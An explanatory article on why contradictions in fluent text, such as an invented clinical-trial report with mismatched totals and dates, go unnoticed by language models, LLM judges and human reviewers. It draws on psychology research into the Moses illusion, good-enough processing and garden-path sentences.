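# Why contradictions in fluent text escape both language models and human reviewers

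## What is a contradiction that reads smoothly, and what does it take to notice one?

A text contradicts itself when two or more of its statements cannot all be true, whatever the facts outside it. Writers have always made this mistake, but it matters more now because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write reports, summaries and case notes for people with little time to check them. The prose is usually grammatical and plausible, and it can read smoothly even when it contains a contradiction. Psychologists have studied for decades why readers miss contradictions, and computer scientists have more recently built programs to find them.

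An invented report on a clinical trial shows what such a text looks like:

> The trial enrolled 480 patients at three sites. Leeds enrolled 210 patients, York 165 and Hull 125. Of the 480 patients, 312 (72%) finished the treatment. All sites closed to new patients in March. Recruitment at Hull was slow at first but picked up in May, when the site enrolled 40 patients.

The three site figures add up to 500, not the stated total of 480. The percentage is also wrong, because 312 is 65% of 480, and 72% would be about 346 patients. Changing the total to 500 does not fix the percentage, since 312 is only 62% of 500. And if all sites closed in March, Hull cannot have enrolled 40 patients in May.

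Yet every sentence reads fine by itself. A trial can have 480 patients, and the site figures are believable. Even the sentence about completion, which contradicts itself, looks normal until someone does the division. Such text is *locally fluent*, meaning it is grammatical and plausible when each sentence is read with only its near neighbours.

An *external error* is a statement that conflicts with the world or a source but not with the rest of the text. Suppose the hospital records show that Hull enrolled 105 patients. The figures then add up to 480, so the 125 was the mistake. Without the records, a reader can tell that at least one of the four figures is wrong, but not which. A hurried editor might change the total to 500, which would make the sum consistent but false.

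In real tests, too, a model's answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Time as Structure* (2026), a paper on deadlines in legal cases, tested several language models with six linked questions about each case, including the deadline, the number of days late and the verdict. The answers have to agree arithmetically, so a mismatch is a contradiction even if nobody knows the right answer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the questions separately, its answers contradicted each other in four of seven cases. When it answered all six in one request, the contradictions disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four. Seven cases is a very small sample and a difference of one verdict could be chance, though a smaller model showed the same pattern.

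### Kinds of contradiction

In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) describe two standards for deciding that statements "cannot all be true". On the strict standard, two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true. On the looser one, which they prefer, two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. In their example, one sentence says that Sally sold a boat to John and the other says that John sold a boat to Sally. Both sales could have happened, but most people read the sentences as conflicting accounts of one sale. The dates in the trial report also contradict each other only on the looser standard. The report gives no years, so Hull's good May could have been in the year before the closure, though few readers would take it that way.

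Two statements must also concern the same thing to contradict each other. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of one statement that a moon of Pluto is about 25 miles across and another that the moon Titan is 5,100 kilometres across. The sizes differ, but the statements don't conflict because they describe different moons. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) likewise instructs a language model to count a pair of sentences as a conflict only if both refer to the same specific fact and their meanings exclude each other.

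By content, contradictions fall roughly into three groups:

- *Numeric* contradictions involve totals, counts and percentages, like the 480 and the 72%.
- *Temporal* ones involve dates, durations and the order of events, like March and May.
- *Logical* ones turn on what the statements imply, as when a text asserts something and later denies it, or draws a conclusion that its own premise rules out.

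The groups overlap. The March sentence conflicts with the May sentence partly because of the dates and partly because "all sites" includes Hull.

ContraDoc, a collection of documents with planted contradictions, uses a finer list of eight types. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each. Some are plain negations, as when a document says that a woman donated her kidney and later that she never donated it. Others involve relations, as when Jane is married to Tom in one place and is his sister in another, or causes that do not match their effects. One type, "factual", covers disagreement with outside knowledge, which is an external error in the sense used above. Surveys of hallucination, the usual word for false or baseless output from a language model, tend to separate factual errors from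 internal contradictions. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, puts factual hallucinations and logical inconsistencies in different categories.

De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, most of them between separate texts. Mismatched numbers or dates made up 29%, the largest share, and the researchers class these as easy for a program to detect. That seems right where two figures describe the same thing, such as two death tolls for one explosion. The contradiction in the trial report is harder to detect, because someone must add three figures together to get one that describes the same thing as another figure in the report.

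### The four steps of noticing

To notice a contradiction, a reader has to represent both statements, recall the first on reaching the second, compare them, and report the conflict. The reader can fail at any of these steps.

Representing a statement means working out what it implies. A reader will notice that "All sites closed in March" conflicts with Hull's busy May only if they have registered that Hull is one of the sites. Sometimes the text never states the implication. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, a study of eye movements, used passages in which dark clouds gather and a man then wears a sunhat. The hat seems odd only to a child who has inferred that it will probably rain.

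Distance makes the second step harder. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, gave adults short stories. In one, two elderly men watch a card game in a park, and after about 70 words on other matters, one of them wants to go back to the chess game. By then the reader is no longer thinking about the card game, so something in the later sentence has to remind them of it. In a long document, a total in the summary and a table forty pages later may share almost no wording that could remind the reader of the total.

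A reader can have both statements in mind and still compare them too coarsely to notice the contradiction. On the account of reading that Frick and Schüler draw on, readers check by quickly matching features, and chess and a card game share most of their features. The same coarse matching may be why people answer when asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. It is nearly useless for figures, because nothing about 210, 165 and 125 looks like a wrong answer.

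A reader can also notice a contradiction and fail to report it. Readers slow down, on average, at a sentence that conflicts with earlier text (the *consistency effect*). Yet Frick and Schüler's participants, whose whole task was to judge each sentence, still failed to flag a large share of the conflicts. Because the slowdown is an average, it does not prove that the people who failed to flag a conflict had registered it, though some may have. A reviewer might also see the mismatch and assume that they have misunderstood the text.

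All of these failures look the same from outside because the reviewer approves the text each time, but they need different remedies. A search function helps a reviewer who has forgotten the earlier figure, but not one who never thought to add up the figures.

### How the work grows

Those steps deal with one pair of statements, but a text with N separate claims has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 200 claims to 400 raises the number of pairs from 19,900 to 79,800, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) uses this growth to classify tasks. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 small checks, one per document, while finding every contradiction among them can take 4,950, one per pair.

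In practice, nobody compares every pair of claims, and often nobody needs to. For example, the number of patients in Leeds cannot conflict with the colour of the tablets. Sorting claims by topic and comparing only those within each topic greatly reduces the work, but it misses conflicts between claims filed under different topics.

Besides taking time, checking every pair makes false alarms more likely, because the chance of at least one rises with the number of comparisons (Song, Son and Lee, 2025, *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*). Even a checker that wrongly flags only one pair in a thousand would produce about 20 false flags over 19,900 pairs.

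Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are taken together. Song and colleagues give three statements about a train: it arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot. The enrolment figures in the trial report work the same way. The total and the three site figures make four claims, and if each patient belongs to one site, any three of those claims can be true together, but all four cannot. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) uses the term "conditional contradiction" for cases where a third document brings two others into conflict. For example, Hull could have recruited in May and recruited only while its grant lasted, but not if a third document dates the end of the grant to March.

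Computer scientists call a group of claims a *minimal unsatisfiable subset* if the claims cannot all be true but removing any one makes the rest consistent. Such groups can be large. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The proof uses graph colouring, which a trial can illustrate. Suppose a trial has three patients and two treatment groups, and the report puts patients A and B in different groups, B and C in different groups, and A and C in different groups. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because two of the patients must share a group. With ten patients and nine groups, the same kind of contradiction takes 45 claims, and deleting any one of them removes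 it.

So even comparing every pair of claims cannot show that a text is consistent. Splitting the document between two reviewers cannot show it either, since each half may be consistent while the two together are not. Checking every group of three claims is hardly practical, because 200 claims form 1,313,400 such groups.

### Measuring detection

*Recall* is the share of real contradictions that a reviewer flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right. Suppose three reviewers each read 20 reports, ten of which contain a contradiction.

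| Reviewer | Flags among the 10 inconsistent reports | Flags among the 10 consistent reports | Recall | Precision | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 1 | 60% | 86% | 1.5 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 90% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Carl | 6 | 4 | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |

Ben catches more inconsistent reports than Anna because he is readier to call a report inconsistent, but he is no better at telling them from consistent ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes sensitivity from response bias. *Sensitivity* is how well someone tells consistent from inconsistent text, and *response bias* is how readily they call a text inconsistent. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of inconsistent reports the reviewer flags, F is the share of consistent reports the reviewer flags, and z converts a share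 into standard deviations on a bell curve. Anna and Ben both have a d′ of about 1.5. Carl has the same recall as Anna but four times as many false alarms, so his d′ is lower.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for people who oversee AI systems. A stern reminder to be careful could make Anna review like Ben, and a manager who looked only at recall would conclude that she had become better at the job.

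Precision also depends on how many of the texts contain a contradiction. If only 10 reports in 100 do, Anna's habits produce 6 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, a precision of 40%, and Ben's precision drops to 20%. Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is misleading when contradictions are rare. Seven of Frick and Schüler's participants called every sentence consistent. Because nearly all the sentences were consistent, answering this way is right about 97% of the time but catches no contradictions.

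A correct verdict on the whole document may also be of little help if it doesn't show where the contradiction is. Tan and colleagues therefore score the sentences that a system offers as evidence. They note that a system could get perfect marks for including the contradictory sentence by listing every sentence in the document. Such a list wouldn't help the user find the contradiction, so precision has to count at the sentence level as well.

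### Models, judges and reviewers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If a model had written the trial report, "72" would have been a likely enough continuation. Nothing in this loop forces the number to agree with the division. A model can work out the division in intermediate steps or call a calculator, but either is additional work.

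Large language models (LLMs) also check text. An *LLM judge* scores or checks output, often another model's, against criteria in its instructions. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and strong ones have agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. But judges also favour text they produced themselves, according to the same paper, and a judge's scores can be very repeatable yet agree only weakly with human scores.

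*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 as a judge to score research reports from nine AI systems. For the consistency score, the judge looked for factual and logical contradictions within each report and gave a lower mark the more it found. The system with the best overall result had the lowest consistency mark. Any score of this kind depends on how many of the contradictions the judge finds, because a report looks more consistent than it is when the judge misses some.

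Some human reviewers rate outputs, and developers use the ratings to compare models or train them. The reviewers' oversights can spread this way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that LLM judges trained on human ratings inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those ratings. Other reviewers approve a particular text before anyone uses it, as when a doctor signs a drafted letter.

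Others oversee a running system and can overrule it. The EU's AI Act makes this a design requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do, such as detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The article does not specify how many faults an overseer has to catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human does not in itself lead to better outcomes.

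## Why do people miss a wrong word in a question they can answer?

People can overlook an error even when they know the fact that exposes it. Psychologists call this a *semantic illusion*. The standard example is the question mentioned earlier, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The usual reply is "two", although it was Noah who took the animals. Since 1981, researchers have used this question and others like it to work out which step of the checking fails.

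### The first experiments

Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people a set of general knowledge questions, four of which contained a wrong name. They told everyone in advance that some questions might be unanswerable as worded. They also asked undistorted questions, such as who took the animals on the Ark, and discarded a person's answer to a distorted question if that person did not know the fact behind it. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who knew the facts still answered as if the name were correct 52.3% of the time.

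In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people whether each was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. This version changed two things at once, putting the wrong name first and asking people to judge a statement instead of answering a question.

Later work suggests that both changes matter. In a doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner (2002) presented the same facts as questions and as statements, and the questions produced more illusions. Brédart and Modolo (1988) used only statements and varied which part was emphasized. People noticed the error more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in a sentence that began "It was two animals of each kind". People also notice fewer errors in subordinate clauses than in main clauses. Baker and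 Wagner (1987) found this using sentences with errors such as naming rats instead of leeches in a description of bloodletting.

A third experiment by Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name, using Moses, Adam, Abraham and Nixon. The closer a name was in meaning to Noah, the more people accepted it, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon.

### Ignorance, careless reading and silent correction

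Lack of knowledge seems to explain little of why people miss a wrong word. Speckmann and Unkelbach had 200 people online answer 40 multiple-choice questions and then 40 open questions about the same facts. Participants knew the right name or term 73% of the time. Dropping every question whose fact a person did not know lowered the share of illusory answers only from 54% to 52%. If anything, this check is too strict. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) reports that people who overlook an error may remember the true fact less well afterwards, so some who fail the check may have known the answer when they first read the question.

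People might also miss a wrong word because they fail to recall a fact they know. In experiments that Büttner describes, Reder and Kusbit (1991) had people study the correct facts first. For example, one fact was that Clark Kent changes into Superman in a phone booth, and the later question said toll booth. Studying made people faster and more accurate overall, but it gave no special help with the distorted questions.

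Even when people miss the wrong word, they must take in enough of its meaning to tell a biblical patriarch from an American president. The Nixon result is the best evidence for this, because it would not matter which name was there if readers skipped it. Erickson and Mattson had people read the questions aloud, and they said "Moses" and still answered "two", but this proves only that they registered the word's sound. Reder and Kusbit timed the reading of each word and found that people spent no less time on the wrong word when they missed it than when they caught it.

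Reder and Kusbit's results are evidence against the idea that people notice the error and politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. They told people either to take each question literally and reject the distorted ones, or to ignore small errors and answer the gist. If people normally notice the error and correct for it, rejecting a question should be at least as easy as answering it, because rejecting it doesn't require the correction. But people who answered the gist were both faster and more accurate.

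Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the politeness explanation more directly by adding "can't say" to the answers for every question, so that anyone who had spotted Moses could choose it without penalty. Their 98 students still gave the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" far more often for distorted questions than for undistorted ones, so they had understood what it was for.

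### Partial matching

The explanation that survives these tests is *partial matching*. Readers accept a sentence because it roughly fits what they know, without checking every term. The Moses question brings the story of the Ark to mind. The animals and the Ark fit that story, and Moses roughly fits too, as an Old Testament leader who took orders from God, so the reader treats the question as sound and recalls the number. Park and Reder (2004) describe a first check that flags possible mismatches and a second that inspects them carefully. A word that the first check doesn't flag therefore never reaches the second.

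Rough matching is usually sensible because people seldom phrase a fact exactly as someone else remembers it, and they sometimes misspeak or mispronounce names. Stopping at every discrepancy would make conversation very slow.

If the account is right, strengthening the link between a wrong name and the rest of the sentence should produce more illusions. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) did this by having people memorise pairs of items, and errors increased, according to Büttner. This is better evidence than a comparison of Moses with Nixon, since those two names differ in many ways besides their closeness to Noah. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) found that a wrong name similar to the right one made people faster when they only had to answer the question, but slower when they had to find the wrong name. A rough match would produce both effects, since it helps a person find the answer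 and hides the error.

A wrong name can also sound like the right one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000) asked people for the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, and they usually accepted the question. The paper attributes this to the sound of the name, but Büttner points out that Louis and Neil Armstrong were both famous Americans and that almost any Armstrong fits a moon landing. Names that overlap in both sound and meaning fool people most. For example, Lyndon Johnson is a good impostor for Andrew Johnson because each became president after an assassination.

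Barton and Sanford (1993) showed that people also miss wrong words that aren't names. They asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried. Anyone who knows what "survivors" means can see the problem, but the word fits a story about an air crash so well that many readers miss it. More people noticed when the accident was a bicycle crash, where readers expect survivors to be mentioned less.

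Partial matching would be a circular explanation if we called two words "similar enough" only because people confused them. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, avoided this by having 25 people rate the similarity beforehand. For each of 20 questions, they chose a strong impostor, such as Moses, and a weak one, such as Goliath. The raters scored how similar each distorted question was to the original on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the strong versions 39 on average and the weak ones 23. Other people then answered one kind or the other with no time limit. They rejected 30% of the questions with strong impostors and 47% of those with weak ones. Similarity therefore matters, but people still failed to reject more than half of the questions with weak impostors.

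### What money changes

If readers match roughly because they don't try harder, paying them for correct answers should help. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with 613 students in all. Some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 for each wrong one, others gained or lost 15 cents, and the rest received only a flat fee. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a student could earn €12 on top of the fee.

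The table gives the average number of each response over both experiments. Each student saw 20 distorted and 20 undistorted questions.

| Stake per answer | Distorted: illusory answer | Distorted: correctly rejected | Distorted: "don't know" | Undistorted: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 15 cents | 8.2 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 30 cents | 7.8 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

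Money reduced the illusory answers by about one in 20. The effect was statistically reliable in the first experiment and in the two experiments pooled, but not in the second alone. Students said "don't know" more often, but the total number of correct answers did not reliably change. They guessed more cautiously, with little sign that they got better at seeing the error. The sensitivity measure introduced earlier, d′, is about 1.1 in every row when calculated from these averages.

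Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that something other than laziness leads people to match a question only partially to what they know. The question contains enough familiar material to trigger the answer even in someone who is trying. Their experiment cannot rule out that a much larger payment would help more, but it is evidence against the idea that people miss such errors mainly because they do not care.

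Other attempts to make people more alert have had a similar drawback. In one experiment that Büttner recounts, people first studied the true facts with the critical name in capitals, as in "NOAH". They later rejected more distorted questions, but also more sound ones. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues saw the same pattern when they told people to aim for accuracy and ignore speed.

### Quick answers and second thoughts

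A popular account of the illusion divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, effortful kind. Intuition produces the answer "two", and only slow thinking can expose the mistake. On this view, a person who gets the question wrong never started thinking slowly and does not suspect an error.

Beucler and colleagues tested both halves of this claim by making people answer each question twice. In their first experiment, 100 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions, ten of them distorted. Before each question, they had to memorize the positions of four crosses in a nine-square grid. They then had five seconds to give the first answer that came to mind, less than the 7.2 seconds people had needed on average to reject a distorted question in an earlier test without a time limit. After answering, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100% and picked out the pattern of crosses they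 had seen. The question then appeared again, and they gave a final answer with no time limit.

The researchers dropped the 18% of trials on which someone missed the deadline or forgot the crosses, because that person might have been thinking slowly or ignoring the memory task. In the remaining trials, people got 20.4% of the distorted questions right at first and 35.9% after thinking. They got 89.1% and 92% of the undistorted questions right, so they were not just guessing under pressure.

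Thinking helped, but people with unlimited time still got almost two thirds of the distorted questions wrong, even though they had been told in the instructions that some questions were impossible to answer.

People were wrong at first and then corrected themselves on 16.7% of the distorted trials, and were right both times on 19.2%. Among people who got at least one final answer right, an average of 46% of each person's correct final answers had been correct from the start. If only slow thinking could expose the error, that figure should have been close to zero.

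However, five seconds may be long enough for some slow thinking. In a second experiment, Beucler and colleagues cut the limit to four seconds and made people remember five dots in a grid of sixteen squares. First answers to distorted questions were right only 13.3% of the time, and the share of correct final answers that had been correct from the start fell to 28%. Some of the quick successes in the first experiment may therefore have involved deliberation. The researchers reply that critics can always ask for more pressure, and that the theory gives no point at which thinking stops counting as slow. That is fair, but they accept that they cannot rule out all deliberation. It is safest to conclude that some people spot the error very quickly and others need to think again.

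Beucler and colleagues infer from confidence ratings that people who err often sense that something is off. In the first experiment, people who gave a wrong first answer to a distorted question were 72% confident on average, while those who answered an undistorted question correctly were 90% confident. The gap was similar in the second experiment, at 71% against 87%.

Differences in knowledge could explain part of the gap. The people who answered the undistorted questions correctly mostly knew the facts, while those who got the distorted ones wrong included some who did not. But a rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain all of it. About 11% of the answers to undistorted questions were wrong, and the people who gave them were only 40% confident. If another 11% of the answers to distorted questions had been wrong for lack of knowledge, with the same 40% confidence, and everyone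 else who erred had been fully confident, average confidence in the wrong answers would have been about 83%, well above the 72% that people reported.

The doubt was also greatest among people who went on to change their answer. Those who stayed wrong were only slightly less confident than people who had answered an undistorted question correctly, and in the first experiment that difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the "don't know" answers. A reviewer who waits to feel doubt before checking may therefore get little warning of the errors that are hardest to see. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a thesis based on recordings of eye movements and brain responses, likewise found only weak signs that people register an anomaly they do not report.

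To explain these results, Beucler and colleagues propose that the Moses question prompts two intuitions at once, the answer "two" and a sense that the man should be Noah. The stronger intuition becomes the first answer, and the closer the two are in strength, the less sure the person feels. On this account, slow thinking can still correct a wrong answer, but the knowledge that exposes the error may already be active before slow thinking begins, so the careful second pass that Park and Reder describe can sometimes be quick.

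The experiment with Moses and Goliath gives this account mixed support. Under time pressure, people rejected 13.5% of the questions with strong impostors and 28.9% of those with weak ones, as one would expect if Goliath makes the correct intuition stronger. But people who accepted a weak impostor should also have felt more doubt than those who accepted a strong one, and their confidence was almost the same, at 73% for weak impostors and 74% for strong ones.

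### Hard-to-read fonts

Making text harder to read is another way to interrupt rough matching. *Processing fluency* is how easily a person takes in a text. People tend to treat easy text as familiar, and familiar text as true. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, therefore expected a hard-to-read font to make readers trust their first answer less.

In the first experiment, 32 students answered two questions, printed either in black Arial or in a grey font that imitates brush strokes. Fifteen of the 17 students who read the clear font (88%) answered "two" to the Moses question, compared with 8 of the 15 who read the grey font (53%). One student in the first group and six in the second correctly wrote "can't say".

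The other question, which contained no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. With the clear font, 88% correctly answered Switzerland, but with the awkward one only 53% did. The rest named another country or wrote that they did not know. So the awkward font made students doubt their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Song and Schwarz argue that the font did not simply make students pay more attention, because closer reading should not have made anyone worse at the Swiss question.

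A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced the Moses question with one that asked what swallowed Joshua in the Bible. The right name is Jonah. The awkward font cut the illusory answers from 47% to 23%. The rise in correct rejections, from 23% to 40%, and the fall in correct answers about Switzerland, from 63% to 50%, could both have been due to chance. When Song and Schwarz combined the two experiments, the improvement on the distorted questions and the decline on the sound one were both statistically significant. The evidence is still limited to 92 students, who each answered one distorted question and one sound question.

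Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the first experiment with 52 people online. They found illusory answers from 23 of 25 people (92%) with the clear font and 18 of 26 (69%) with the awkward one, a difference that just reaches significance (p = 0.04). This result is fragile because their published code removes one person who failed the knowledge check from the total, but not from the count of illusory answers. If that person answered "two", the clear-font figure should be 22 of 25, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.10). They did not report whether the awkward font again hurt answers to the Swiss question.

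The evidence for hard-to-read fonts is weaker in a related task, solving trick arithmetic problems. A well-known early experiment found that people solved more of these problems when the print was hard to read, but when Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it, they found no effect on the number solved. Such a font might still help with Moses questions, which are a different task. But the evidence for printing every report in a hard-to-read font is thin, and existing results suggest that it might also make reviewers doubt correct sentences.

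These experiments changed only the typeface, not the wording, so they don't show whether well-written text also makes readers less careful, though it may.

### Checking against memory and checking against the text

The Moses question contains an external error, since it conflicts only with the Bible. Someone who had never heard of the Ark would find nothing wrong with the sentence. The experiments therefore show how people check a sentence against something they learned long ago, which is a different task from checking one sentence against another.

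The difference matters for partial matching because a reader of the invented trial report has no stored story about recruitment at Hull for the text to resemble. They first saw the figure that exposes the error a few lines earlier and may already have forgotten it. But they can look back at it, whereas people in the Moses experiments had to rely on memory.

The question about burying survivors comes closest to an internal contradiction, since "survivors" and "buried" clash whatever the facts of the crash. But both words are in the same short question, so the reader doesn't have to recall an earlier sentence to compare them.

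## How much of a sentence's meaning do readers work out?

Someone who overlooks Moses has still understood most of the question. In other experiments, people misunderstand who did what, even in a short sentence with no false name. They fail at the first of the four steps, representing the statement. A reader who misunderstands a sentence may not notice that its real meaning conflicts with another part of the text.

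In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) proposed that people often interpret a sentence only in as much detail as the task seems to need, an idea called *good-enough processing*. Earlier theories, by contrast, assumed that readers combine the words by the rules of grammar and arrive at a complete and accurate meaning.

Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, give the example "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars". A listener who thinks about it will decide that the audience member has the binoculars, since singers rarely need them, but one who only has to nod may never decide who has them. Ferreira and Patson still think people mostly get the right meaning, or one whose errors do no harm.

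Swets and colleagues (2008) found signs of such indecision in reading times. They used sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", where either woman could have done the scratching. In other versions a son replaced the maid, so "himself" or "herself" showed who had done it. People read the ambiguous version faster, which suggests that they had not stopped to choose. But Acuña-Fariña points out in *Parsers and Grammars* (2022) that this happened when the questions that followed were superficial. When the questions were about the ambiguity, most of the speed advantage disappeared. A reviewer who only has to say whether a report is clear may likewise read it less closely than one who has to say what it claims.

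### First readings that persist

A *garden-path sentence* leads readers to a wrong interpretation that they then have to revise. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", the baby at first seems to be what Anna dressed. But "spit up" needs a subject, and the baby is the only candidate. That leaves "dressed" without an object, so it means that Anna dressed herself. She may have dressed the baby too, but that isn't part of the sentence's meaning.

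Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested whether readers finish this revision. In one experiment, 36 students read sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" at their own pace. After the sentence disappeared, they answered "Did Bill hunt the deer?" They wrongly said "yes" 36.1% of the time, compared with 13.5% when the sentence gave Bill something else to hunt ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods") and 21.2% when the deer "paced in the zoo", where hunting is unlikely. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

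A "yes" could still be a sensible guess, since a man is hunting and a deer is nearby. Christianson and colleagues therefore turned to verbs like "dress" and "bathe", which mean dressing or bathing oneself when they have no object. They also prevented the misreading by reversing the clauses in one experiment, so that the sentence ended "while Anna dressed", and by adding a comma after "dressed" in another. Each experiment had 16 students. The table gives the share of wrong "yes" answers.

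| Version of the sentence | Verbs like "dress" | Verbs like "hunt" |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: misleading order | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| First experiment: clauses reversed | 12.5% | 49.0% |
| Second experiment: no comma | 57.3% | 71.9% |
| Second experiment: comma added | 11.5% | 41.7% |

With verbs like "dress", most of the wrong answers disappear when nothing prompts the misreading, so guessing explains few of them. With verbs like "hunt", readers answer "yes" more than 40% of the time from guessing alone. Only the first column supports Ferreira and Patson's statement that a comma or a reversed order almost always prevents the mistake.

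In another of the experiments, 24 students read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". Asked whether the steak fell, they were right about 88% of the time. Asked whether Harry chewed the steak, they wrongly answered "yes" 62% of the time. Some of those answers were guesses, but the pattern suggests that readers often revised their first reading only in part, taking the steak as the subject of "fell" while still treating it as the object of "chewed".

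### Did the question plant the mistake?

Asking "Did Anna dress the baby?" might revive the first interpretation in someone who had already dropped it. To avoid this, Patson and colleagues asked people to recall similar sentences instead. Ferreira and Patson report that most people still recalled the wrong event. But recall, like answering a question, comes after reading, so people may have reconstructed what they had forgotten.

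Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) have better evidence because they tracked readers' eyes during reading. One of their texts began "While Frank dried off the truck that was dark green was peed on", and the next sentence mentioned Frank "drying himself off". Readers slowed down there if the first sentence had no comma after "off", apparently because they had kept the mistaken idea that Frank was drying the truck. The effect depended on the misreading being plausible, as it was with the truck but not with the grass that replaced it in another version.

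The same researchers found that readers do work out the correct grammar. One sentence began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". Readers slowed down after "himself", which they would have no reason to do unless they had taken the mother as the subject of "gave". So readers can reach the correct analysis and still keep parts of the wrong one.

In the simplest version of the theory, people misread because they stop working too soon. Qian and colleagues (2018) found evidence against this. They measured reading times and a brain response linked to revising a sentence's structure, and neither differed between trials that people later answered correctly and trials they got wrong. People had apparently worked just as hard when they answered incorrectly. Chromý (2022) found that garden-path sentences in Czech also raised errors on questions about interpretations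 that no one would have formed while reading, so some of the wrong answers may come from general difficulty.

### Unlikely events in ordinary sentences

Garden-path sentences are rare in edited prose, but passives are common. Ferreira (2003) played students recordings of sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and asked who did the action. According to Ferreira and Patson, a large proportion gave the wrong answer, although the recording was clear and there was little time pressure. Ferreira argues that listeners use a rule of thumb in which the first noun names the doer and the second names whoever the action affects. The rule works for most English sentences but fails for passives, and in this example it also gives the more believable event, a dog biting a man. Rare grammar doesn't explain the errors, because students had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", a less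 common construction.

Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, replicated the finding for events that are implausible but not impossible. Researchers disagree about when the error happens. Bader and Meng (2018) ran a similar experiment in German, in which people made mistakes when naming the doer but not when judging whether the sentence was plausible. Yet a person has to know which did the ruining to see that a roast ruining a cook is odd. Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, likewise argues that people understand such sentences well and go wrong only in the later judgement.

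If they are right, a reviewer would register an odd claim on first reading but might later misremember who did what. The reviewer could still miss a contradiction, because reviewers are often relying on memory of the first sentence when they reach the one that conflicts with it.

### "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"

Most people take this sentence to mean that every head injury deserves attention. Wason and Reich (1979) showed that it means the opposite. They compared it with "No missile is too small to be banned", which people correctly understand as a call to ban all missiles, however small. The two sentences have the same form, and the literal meaning of the first comes out in three steps:

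1. "Too small to be banned" means so small that it should not be banned. In the same way, "too trivial to be ignored" means so trivial that it should not be ignored.
2. "No head injury is" denies that any such injury exists. There is no head injury so trivial that it should not be ignored.
3. The two negatives cancel out. Every head injury should be ignored, however trivial.

That meaning is bad medical advice, and it implies that triviality is a reason not to ignore something. A writer who wanted the sensible message could have written "No head injury is too trivial to be treated".

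Fewer than one in ten of Wason and Reich's participants interpreted the sentence correctly, and many people find the literal meaning hard to accept even after an explanation. Psychologists call these *depth-charge sentences*, by analogy with a bomb that explodes some time after it is dropped.

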